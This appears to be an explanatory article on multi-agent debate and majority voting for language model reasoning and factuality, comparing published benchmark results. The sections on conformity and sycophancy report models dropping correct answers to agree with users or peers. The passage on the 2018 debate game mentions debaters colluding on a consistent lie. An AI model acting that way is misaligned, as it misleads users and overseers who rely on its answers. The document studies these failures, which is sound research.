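# Cooperative multi-agent debate for language model reasoning and factuality

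## Two kinds of debate between language models

Multi-agent debate is a family of methods in which two or more language models answer the same question and then respond to one another's answers. The name covers two ideas. In 2018, three researchers at OpenAI proposed a contest between two AI systems before a human judge, as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In 2023, a group at MIT and Google Brain tried a more cooperative method, hoping to get more right answers. They gave several copies of ChatGPT the same question, showed each copy what the others had written, and asked it to answer again.

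A simpler method than cooperative debate, which also takes less computation, is majority voting. The same model answers a question several times independently, and the most common answer is used. Most arguments about whether cooperative debate works are about whether it beats majority voting.

### Sampling and voting

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. One different word early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and conclusion, so a model that samples will often give different answers when asked the same question several times. Each run is a copy of the model, with the same weights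 (the numbers set by training) but different random draws.

Researchers usually also ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of sampling with this technique. Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted the first 20 miles but not the last 15 and answered 40. Two sampled answers were both 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

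Their method, self-consistency, samples a number of independent answers, discards the reasoning and takes a majority vote, which in this literature means choosing the most frequent answer even if it falls short of half. It assumes that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The researchers say that five or ten samples would have captured most of the gain in most cases. The method needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or option letters, so there is no obvious way to apply it to essays.

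The arithmetic behind voting is old. Suppose a question has two options and five copies answer it independently, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

So if five copies are each right 60% of the time, the panel is right about 68% of the time, and a panel of 25 such copies is right about 85% of the time. This is the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. A panel also does worse than its members when each is right less than half the time, so five copies that are each right 40% of the time make a panel that is right 32% of the time.

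When a question has more than two possible answers, a model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers scatter. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the correct answer can then get more votes than any single wrong one. The form of the answer therefore matters when comparing results across test sets. Research on debate often uses the same few. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems with a number as the answer. GSM-Hard uses the same problems with much larger numbers, so the arithmetic is harder but the reasoning is the same. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten options. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with four options each, and researchers often use only its 198-question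 Diamond subset. Blind guessing scores 25% on MMLU and GPQA, roughly 10% on MMLU-Pro and close to 0% on GSM8K and GSM-Hard.

### When the errors are shared

The 68% depends on the five copies making their mistakes independently, and copies of one model don't. They share weights and training, and a question that trips one of them tends to trip the rest. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), an account of an entry in a mathematics competition for AI systems, puts this as a formula for the number of votes that a panel is effectively worth:

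N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. At ρ = 0.3, eight answers count as 2.6 votes. Adding more hardly helps, since the total stays below 1/ρ, about 3.3 votes, no matter how many copies are run. The competition team tried to lower ρ by giving the copies different reasoning strategies, and reports that the idea failed.

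Voting can also lower the score of a model that averages 60%. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of a test's questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Taking the majority of five votes raises its accuracy to 99% on the first half but lowers it to 16% on the second, so its overall score falls to just under 58%. Voting makes the model's usual answer more likely to win, whether or not that answer is right.

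Something similar happens on real questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. The average score still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were fewer but larger. Both models started not far above guessing, so the finding applies to questions that are too hard for the model, and one shouldn't expect it from a strong model on GSM8K.

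Stronger reasoning doesn't stop models from making the same mistakes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide in Qwen3, a model family whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, it rose from 0.59 to 0.77, compared with about 0.11 for wrong answers picked at random from nine options. Voting suffered less than this increase suggests. The model was also wrong less often with reasoning on, and on the mathematics set voting recovered about a quarter of the available improvement in either mode.

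Mixing models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on MMLU questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against one third by chance. The rate was higher for pairs of more accurate models. On a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% for a majority vote of fifteen models and 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. The 98.4% figure overstates what the group knew, since fifteen random guesses at a four-option question would include the right option about 99% of the time.

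Still, it shows where a discussion might help. A vote counts answers but ignores the reasons for them, so if one copy solves the problem correctly and four make the same mistake, the wrong answer always wins. A reader who could follow the lone copy's working might see that it is right.

### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate with a human judge as a way to train AI systems to do what people want. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For others, a person can't do the task but can recognize a good result, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. The paper is concerned with harder tasks, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find, so people can't tell which answers to reward.

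Their solution is a game with two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, and a human judge. Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss. The debaters learn by playing against each other, much as programs learned Go through self-play.

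The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each stage, the judge alone would have settled on an answer without knowing the next fact, which the opposing debater has a reason to supply.

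Irving and colleagues' case that debate favors the truth rests on one claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether the claim holds is an empirical matter, but they support it with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below about a million. The judge can't count them all, but can add and can check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to state the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty splits the dispute is about whether one particular number is prime. The paper shows that, with perfect play, a judge with modest computing power can use such debates to settle every problem in a class called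 PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger than the class of problems whose answers such a judge could check directly.

That result, offered only as an analogy, assumes ideal players, a judge who makes no mistakes, and an honest debater who can carry out enormously long computations. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, later designed versions in which the honest debater wins with a manageable amount of computation. In the 2018 paper's only experiment, which was small, a classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels, each arguing for its own digit, the classifier chose the honest program's digit 88.9% of the time.

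The debaters in this game may give the same answer if each expects to win with it. A debater who abandons its argument for a new one loses. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should have won. Irving and colleagues concede that this rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk. They also considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it because the two could collude on a consistent lie.

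Researchers now classify this work as scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker evaluator supervise a stronger system. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised two early questions about it: whether lying is still harder than telling the truth when the facts are no longer easy to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are.

### Debate toward a shared answer

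The 2023 version of debate is cooperative and has no winner. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) have several copies of a model first answer independently. In each later round, every copy reads the others' latest answers and writes a new one. The aim is for the copies to reach "a single common answer", and there is usually no judge to persuade. Du and colleagues did no training and changed only the input to an already trained model. The 2018 game, by contrast, is a way to train debaters, which can skip the debate after training and give only their opening answer.

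Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate for oversight from debate for answer generation. In practice, people combine features of both. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Du's group wants the agents to reach a common answer, while another early group, led by Chan, doesn't require one. A third, led by Liang, has its agents argue "tit for tat" under a judge. This resembles the 2018 game, but the aim is to get better answers from the models.

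The purpose of a debate determines what counts as success. An oversight debate succeeds if the judge ends up right about things the judge couldn't have settled alone. A cooperative debate succeeds if it beats what the same model would have scored without the exchange, including the score from a plain vote over its answers. A debater that changes its answer loses the 2018 game, whereas a cooperative debate can improve on the initial answers only if the models change them.

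### Conformity and sycophancy

A copy can change its answer just because its peers hold a different one, which is called conformity. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments from the 1950s, people gave plainly wrong answers to a simple visual question after everyone before them had done so. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, ran the same test on language models. Asked for the oldest college in Cambridge, a model correctly answered Peterhouse, but it switched to King's College after several other participants had all given that answer. The others gave no reasons, so the model had only their number to go on. When the others gave a random mix of wrong answers instead of the same one, accuracy barely changed for the model tested this way, a small Llama. Models conformed more on questions where they had initially been less confident.

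Those were small models from 2024, but *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports conformity in every frontier model tested. Conformity was strong when the suggested answer was close to what the model would have produced on its own and negligible when it was far off. Ten peers often had no more effect than five. Copies of a single model are likely to suggest such close answers to one another.

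Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 which country grew the most rice in 2020. It correctly answered China, but when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions where the researchers challenged it this way. They attribute sycophancy partly to training on human ratings, since people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

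The two tendencies are hard to separate in a cooperative debate because a model typically receives the other copies' answers inside a user's message. They may even be the same tendency. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models shift toward an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's own belief, and the paper treats sycophancy as a failure of the ordinary process by which models revise their answers in response to new text. If that is right, making a model less sycophantic may also make it less responsive to good arguments. Experimenters also can't tell from a copy's switch to its peers' answer alone whether it followed their reasoning or was swayed by how many of them gave that answer.

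## Three copies of ChatGPT, and a repeat at equal budget

Du and colleagues posted their paper on cooperative debate in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They take inspiration from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes intelligence as the joint work of many simple parts. They explain the idea with a student checking an exam answer for the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. The student can notice the right angle and take half of 3 × 4, and can also find an angle with the law of cosines and compute the area from that. If both methods give 6, the answer is probably right, and if they differ, the student looks for a mistake in both.

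Du's group hoped that copies of a language model could do this for one another. The comparison is a little generous to the method, because copies of one model often make the same mistake, which two different calculations rarely do. But the group found that copies of ChatGPT gave quite varied answers to the same question, and without some disagreement a panel has nothing to discuss.

### The protocol

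Du and colleagues released their code, and the steps are easy to follow in the script for GSM8K.

The script sends the same problem to three copies of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301), with an instruction to explain the reasoning and end with a single number. The copies answer separately. Up to this point the procedure is the same as self-consistency with three samples.

The program then sends each copy a message containing the other two copies' full solutions, including their reasoning, and asks it to use them as additional information and answer the problem, which the message repeats. Each copy also has its own earlier answer in the conversation when it writes its new solution. Every copy in a round reads answers from the previous step, so the order in which the program calls the copies doesn't matter. The program can repeat this for any number of rounds, pasting in the latest answers each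 time. At the end, it extracts the number from each copy's last solution and takes the most frequent one. If all three differ, it takes the first copy's.

In the debate, each copy simply gets the other two copies' worked solutions and another try. The message includes no instruction to argue, look for mistakes in the other solutions, or agree, and it doesn't identify the other agents as the same model.

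Du and colleagues found that changing a few words of this message made debates shorter or longer. The prompt for short debates reads "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response". The prompt for long debates offers the same opinions "as additional advice", which leaves a copy freer to keep its own answer, and copies given this prompt took longer to agree.

The group describes debate as a game with several players, which in general need not converge, but reports that in practice the copies almost always settled on one answer. They found the copies "agreeable" and suggested that this came from training the model to follow instructions and please human raters. The 2023 version adds that prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers, which fits a little awkwardly with the method's aim of consensus.

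### The treasure chest

The paper's main illustration uses two copies and a problem about a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so 595 gems in all.

Copy 2 gets this right at once. Copy 1 calls the number of rubies x and never works out that x is 175 − 35. It also misreads the number of emeralds as 2(x − 35), so its total is 3x + 105. It then tries a few values, assumes without justification that the total should be low, settles on 40 rubies and answers 225.

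After the copies read each other's solutions, copy 2 keeps its answer of 595. Copy 1 now correctly computes 140 rubies and credits the other agent for this. But it repeats part of its old mistake by subtracting 35 from the emeralds, which gives 245 emeralds and a total of 560. In the next round it writes that it agrees with the agent who found 140 rubies and 595 gems, and both copies end on 595.

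Copy 1 got 560 by redoing the sum with one number corrected. It can't have taken that answer from copy 2, since neither copy had given it before. When copy 1 then moved to 595, it did no new calculation and only stated its agreement. It may have followed copy 2's working or just deferred to an answer that copy 2 had given twice. Copy 2 wrote that it agreed with "the second agent", who had found 595, but the only peer answer it had seen was 225. It had mistaken its own earlier answer for another agent's.

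A vote couldn't have settled this problem, since each copy gave a different answer. In other examples, a vote over the initial answers would certainly have failed. Du and colleagues show three copies calculating 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26, which is 160. The copies first answered 236, −214 and 210, and after one round all three had 160. In another case, two copies first gave 269 and 369 for a sum that comes to 275, and both then corrected their answers.

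The group concludes that debate does more than spread a right answer that one copy already had. The examples support that, though the paper doesn't count how often it happened. They don't show whether a copy found the right step in a peer's working or succeeded simply because it tried again. A single copy got 67% of these sums right, so a fresh attempt after three failures would also have had a fair chance.

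### The scores

The paper's three reasoning tasks are arithmetic, word problems and chess. For arithmetic, the program drew six whole numbers below 30 and put them into an expression like the ones above. The word problems were 100 questions from GSM8K. For chess, the copies saw the first 14 moves of a grandmaster game and chose the next one, and the chess engine Stockfish scored the resulting position.

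Du and colleagues compared debate with three other methods: one copy answering once, one copy answering and then checking its own work, and three copies answering separately and then voting. The figures below come from the version of the paper they published at a machine-learning conference in 2024.

| Method | Arithmetic (% right) | GSM8K (% right) | Chess (Stockfish score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 91.4 ± 10.6 |
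| One copy, self-revision | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 102.1 ± 11.9 |
| Majority vote of three | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 105.2 ± 5.9 |
| Debate between three | 81.8 ± 2.3 | 85.0 ± 3.5 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |

Debate has the best score in every column. Its lead over majority voting was larger in the version that Du and colleagues posted in 2023, where voting scored only 69.0% on arithmetic and 102.2 on chess. The debate scores are the same in both versions, but voting scored higher in the published one, which cut debate's lead on arithmetic from 12.8 points to 6.8.

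The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which measure how much a score would typically move if the researchers drew a different set of questions of the same size. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by 4 points, which is 4 questions out of 100. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is about

√(3.5² + 3.9²) ≈ 5.2 points

so the gap is smaller than its own standard error, and the experiment can't tell it from chance. (Both methods answered the same questions, which could shrink the error somewhat, but the paper doesn't give the data to work that out.) The evidence is better for the other two tasks, where the leads over the published vote come to about 1.5 standard errors on arithmetic and 1.8 on chess. The clearest result is that three copies debating beat one copy answering once on arithmetic, by nearly 15 points. Nobody should find that surprising, since debate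 gets several attempts at each problem and the lone copy gets one.

The group reported further gains from more copies and more rounds, but used three copies mainly to save money. They also reported gains on factual tasks, including biographies of computer scientists.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the copies sometimes converged on a wrong answer, yet still confidently affirmed that it was right and consistent with what the other agents had found. They attribute this partly to language models' failure to express their uncertainty. If three copies all answer 595 without seeing each other's work, their agreement is some evidence for 595, but the same agreement after two rounds of reading one another's answers is weaker evidence, because one copy could have persuaded the others.

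### Counting the answers

In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reran the GSM8K experiment for *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They used the same prompts and the same version of ChatGPT, again with three copies and two rounds. They tested all 1,319 problems in the test set instead of the 100 that Du's group had used, which cut the standard error of a score from about 4 points to about 1.

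They also changed what debate had to beat. Each copy in a debate writes an initial answer and then another in every round, so n copies debating for r rounds produce n × (r + 1) answers. Three copies produce 6 answers in a one-round debate and 9 in a two-round debate. The majority vote in Du's comparison had only 3. Huang and colleagues therefore ran self-consistency with 3, 6 and 9 answers, and found the following percentages right:

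| Answers used | Self-consistency | Debate between three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 | n/a |
| 3 | 82.5 | n/a |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 (two rounds) |

The scores for a single answer and for a vote of three are close to those Du's group found, and debate's score of 83 is within a standard error of their 85. Debate among three copies beat a single copy by six or seven points in the larger test and by eight in the smaller one, but a plain vote with the same number of answers beat debate.

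A debate begins with three independent answers, and a vote over three such answers scored 82.5%. One round of discussion, which adds three more answers, raised the score to 83.2%, or about nine more of the 1,319 problems. Adding three more independent answers to the vote instead raised it to 85.3%, or about 37 more problems. A second round of discussion lowered debate's score slightly, while three more independent answers raised the vote's to 88.2%. At nine answers each, voting was ahead by about 69 problems. Huang's group gives no error bars, but with a standard error of around 1.4 points on the difference, this 5.2-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.1-point gap at six answers is less certain.

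This is why a vote over three answers was too weak a baseline. On these problems, voting over nine answers instead of three raised the score by 5.7 points, more than debate's lead in the original experiment. Comparing nine answers from debate with a vote over three credits the discussion with gains that six more samples would have produced without it.

Comparing debate with a vote among three answers makes sense for a narrower question, whether a panel that already has three answers does better by discussing them or by voting immediately. On GSM8K, discussion helped by at most 0.7 points, a difference the experiment can't distinguish from zero. But anyone deciding how to use a model would want to know the best way to use nine answers, and here it was to have the copies answer independently. Counting answers also favors debate, because a copy that revises has to read its peers' solutions,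 which uses additional tokens.

It is unclear whether Du's panel used six or nine answers per question, because the numbering of rounds varies. The paper describes "two rounds of debate". Its diagrams label the independent answers Round 1, while slides for Du's 2026 talk at ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, label them Round 0. The released code generates GSM8K answers with three copies and two passes, including the independent one, for a total of six. But the script that scores them opens a file named for three copies and three passes, which would make nine. The reported 85.0% could come from either. This doesn't affect the conclusion, since Huang's group tested both numbers and voting beat debate both times.

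The protocol shows why debate gets less out of its answers than self-consistency does. After a two-round debate, the program counts only the last three of the nine answers, and those three are not independent because every copy has read the others' work. If the copies have fully converged, the final vote is one answer counted three times. Self-consistency counts all nine of its answers, so each debated answer has to be a good deal better than a fresh one to make up for the votes that debate discards.

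The majority vote of nine copies was correct on 88.2% of problems. If the copies' errors were independent, with each copy right 76.7% of the time, the majority would be correct on about 96%. The gap reflects how often copies of ChatGPT get the same questions wrong. A good discussion might in principle correct some of those shared mistakes, as it did in the arithmetic examples, but on GSM8K it didn't correct enough of them to match voting.

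Huang and colleagues go further and argue that debate is just another way of making several answers consistent, not a form of debate or critique. For them, the only difference from self-consistency is "whether voting is model-driven or purely based on counts". That seems too strong. A vote can only return an answer that some copy gave, and the copies in Du's examples reached right answers that none of them had given at the start. Still, in Huang's tests, letting ChatGPT weigh the answers worked less well on balance than counting them. Huang and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to show that debate corrects reasoning should first remove the gain that comes from choosing among several answers.

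The replication covers one model and one panel size on one set of problems, GSM8K. That set suits voting well, because its wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Huang's group didn't rerun arithmetic or chess, where debate's lead over a three-answer vote had been larger, so these two papers don't show whether debate would have beaten a vote of equal size on those tasks.

### A copy revising alone

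Debate mixes two things, a second attempt and the sight of other people's work. Most of Huang and colleagues' paper is about the second attempt by itself. They asked a model to answer a question, then to review its answer and find problems with it, and then to answer again in light of the review. They did this for up to two rounds with four models, on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, while the other models answered 200 randomly chosen questions from each. The table gives the percentage right:

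| Model | GSM8K: first answer | After one revision | After two | CommonSenseQA: first answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

No score rose after revision. Some of the drops are tiny, such as GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of 1.5 points on GSM8K, which is three questions out of 200. But GPT-3.5 lost nearly half its right answers on CommonSenseQA. Huang's group attributes this drop to the wrong options, which are usually somewhat relevant to the question, so a model asked to find problems with its answer can easily switch to one of them.

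In one of their GSM8K examples, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake it hadn't made and changed the answer. The same request worked as intended in another example, where Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests. The model had allowed for absent guests twice, and on review it found the error and corrected the cost from $18 to $24. Across all of GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

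The wording of the request mattered, so the researchers tried two other wordings, including one that asked the model to check whether its answer was correct. Accuracy still fell every time with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2.

These results contradicted earlier studies in which revision had helped a great deal. Huang's group found that the earlier experiments had used the known right answer to decide when to stop revising, so a model could not change an answer that was already correct. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K with that help, but the gain vanished without it because the models couldn't tell which answers needed revising, even though they could produce better ones on a second try.

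Another apparent gain came from vague instructions. In an earlier experiment, a model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words, and revision seemed to help because the model added words it had left out. But the original prompt hadn't clearly said that every word must appear. When Huang's group put that in the first prompt, the first answers covered 81.8% of the words, more than the earlier study's revised answers, and asking for a revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

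In Du's experiment, self-revision raised ChatGPT's arithmetic score by 5 points and lowered its GSM8K score by 2, both within the noise for 100 problems. Given this and Huang's larger test, it's safe to say that a second look alone didn't help ChatGPT with word problems. A debating copy that improves on GSM8K therefore probably gets something from its peers' solutions. But it still has to judge whether an answer is right, which it fails to do when working alone, and it now has three answers to judge instead of one.

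Both papers are from 2023, and OpenAI replaced these versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 long ago, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. GPT-4 was already right on 95.5% of Huang's GSM8K sample with a single answer, which left very little room for any method to improve. The way of counting answers doesn't depend on the model, so it applies equally to newer experiments.

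### One design, widely copied

In a July 2026 review, Motger and colleagues found 14 studies of multi-agent debate from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025. Their search ended in July 2025, so the last figure covers only about half a year. Some of the 141 studies test more than one design, and the reviewers counted 151 designs.

Most of the designs are similar to Du's. In 88.7% of them, each agent reads the same agents throughout the debate, and in 72.2% every agent reads every other. Agents pass on their answers word for word in 86.1%, and in 94.7% they remember nothing from earlier debates. In 81.5%, all the agents in a debate are copies of the same model, and more than three quarters of the designs use a model from the GPT family. Of the 97 designs that define how to settle on a final answer, 46.4% use a majority vote, the most common method, and 20.6% continue until all agents agree.

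Researchers have changed Du's protocol mainly by giving the participants different roles. Just over half the designs in the review give agents different personas, such as experts in different fields, and in 39.1% a judge makes the final decision. The judge is a language model, since the review excludes debates with human participants.

According to the reviewers, the standard design spread "by convention rather than systematic comparison". Few studies have tested it against alternatives, and some that did found that the alternatives performed well. In one, agents read only a few neighbours' answers, which took much less computation and left accuracy as good or better. This suggests that the default, in which every copy reads every answer, may use the most computation and also make the copies' answers alike most quickly.

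The review started from a deliberately narrow search of a single database and followed citations only one step in each direction from the papers it found. One person extracted the data from each paper, and 45 of the 141 studies were preprints. The review also counted how researchers set up debates without checking whether the debates worked, so its figures show that Du's design is popular but not whether it is effective.

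Huang and colleagues asked in 2023 that every new method of this kind report its cost and be compared with a strong baseline such as self-consistency. Motger and colleagues found that researchers rarely report accuracy together with the tokens or time used. They also found that papers often leave parts of the set-up unstated, although a debate involves about a dozen design decisions. When two papers report different gains from debate, a reader often can't tell whether the method differed or only the settings.

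## Factual accuracy: biographies and other written text

The answers in the experiments so far were numbers, option letters or chess moves, which a program can check. But people often ask language models for prose, and a fluent paragraph can still give the wrong year or university. Models often fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions, called hallucinations. Du's group thought debate would reduce these too, and built a test to find out.

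### Biographies of 524 computer scientists

In early trials, Du and colleagues found that language models got many facts wrong in biographies, especially institutions and dates. They compiled reference facts about 524 well-known computer scientists from Wikipedia and asked ChatGPT for a bullet-point biography of each. In the debate, they asked each copy of the model to "closely examine" all the biographies, including its own, which is a stronger instruction to look for mistakes than the one they used for GSM8K.

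ChatGPT also did the marking. For each reference fact, the researchers showed it the generated biography and asked whether the two were consistent, with yes, no or uncertain as the possible answers. They ignored the uncertain cases. The paper's description of the scoring is garbled, but the score appears to be the percentage of yes answers among the rest. Other researchers have reused the task with much the same marking. In *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025), GPT-3.5 again compares the generated bullets with the reference ones.

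Du's group also tested factual accuracy with 100 questions from MMLU and a chess task. In the chess task, a copy of the model read the moves of a game and had to name a square to which a given piece could legally move. They counted an illegal move as a kind of hallucination.

| Method | Biographies (%) | MMLU (%) | Legal chess moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 29.3 ± 2.6 |
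| One copy, self-revision | 68.3 ± 2.9 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 38.8 ± 2.9 |
| Debate between three | 73.8 ± 2.3 | 71.1 ± 4.6 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

Debate led on all three tasks. Its lead over a single copy is about 4 standard errors on chess moves, 2.5 on biographies and only 1 on MMLU. Against self-revision, the lead on biographies falls to 1.5 standard errors. So there is decent evidence that three debating copies wrote better biographies, by this measure, than one copy writing once.

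### What happens to a disputed fact

Du and colleagues noticed that when ChatGPT was uncertain about a fact, its copies gave different versions of it. Disagreement between copies was a better sign of uncertainty than their self-reported confidence, which was high for every version. After reading the biographies the others had written, the copies tended to drop the facts they disagreed on or quickly settle on a shared version that was more often right. When every copy had started with the same fact, the researchers found it very hard to persuade any of them to change it. They suggest that ease of persuasion could be used to measure a model's uncertainty.

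Suppose a scientist finished her doctorate in 1968, and three copies of a model write biographies that date it to 1968, 1970 and 1971. If all three omit the date after debating, the debate has removed two errors and one correct fact. If all three settle on 1968, it has corrected both errors. If all three settle on 1970, a reader who compares them would be more misled than before, because the biographies now agree.

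The score doesn't distinguish leaving a fact out from getting it right. A biography that doesn't mention the doctorate is consistent with any date, so ChatGPT should mark it "uncertain" or even "yes", and neither does much harm to the score. Say ChatGPT gives a clear verdict on 100 facts, 66 of them yes and 34 no, which matches the single copy's score. If the copy now drops 11 of its 34 wrong statements and adds nothing, its score becomes

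66 / (66 + 23) ≈ 74%

which is the score for debate. The whole gain could therefore have come from writing less. That may be an improvement for the reader, but it doesn't mean that the copies worked out any facts they had got wrong.

Du and colleagues don't count how often the copies dropped, corrected or jointly adopted a false statement. They acknowledge that the scoring misses false statements about anything the reference facts don't cover, so a debated biography could contain newly invented claims without lowering its score.

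### Agreement between copies with the same training

Du's group compares debate to checking a biography against several sources. A fact that appears in all of them is probably right, and one that varies needs a closer look. Books by different authors tend to contain different mistakes, so their agreement is useful evidence. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

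Some made-up numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose a copy includes a particular true fact in its biography 90% of the time. Most false statements are random slips, and any one slip turns up only 10% of the time. But one false statement in ten is something the model learned wrongly, and copies repeat it 90% of the time, just as they would a true one. The chance that three independent copies all make the statement is then

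if it is true: 0.9³ ≈ 0.73

if it is false: 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.074

Three matching biographies are about ten times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false. That ratio would be 729 if all the errors were random slips. One copy alone already gives a ratio of 5, and a hundred matching copies would still give only 10, because the only false statements they would all repeat are the ones the model learned wrongly.

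Comparing copies therefore works well for catching random slips but poorly for catching learned mistakes. Debate has the same weakness, perhaps more severely, since a copy that is hard to persuade may be sure of something false. Catching a learned mistake takes evidence from outside the model. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes a system that looks for such evidence when checking long answers written by another model. One agent splits the answer into single claims, a jury of agents with different professional roles retrieves outside information and debates whether each claim is true, and a judge combines their verdicts into a score. These agents debate the accuracy of an existing text, whereas Du's copies wrote the text themselves.

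### The missing baseline

Du et al. left majority voting out of their table of factual results as "not directly applicable" because individual responses are hard to compare. That is a fair reason for biographies, since no two are the same. But MMLU answers are option letters and chess answers are squares, so a program could count the votes for both.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small and medium-sized open models on 100 MMLU questions each. On average, one copy scored 69.9%, a debate between three copies scored 76.5%, and a vote over nine independent answers, the same number that the debate generated, scored 76.8%. Debate gained 6.6 points over a single copy, close to the 7.2 points in Du's experiment, but voting gained 6.9 points, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting.

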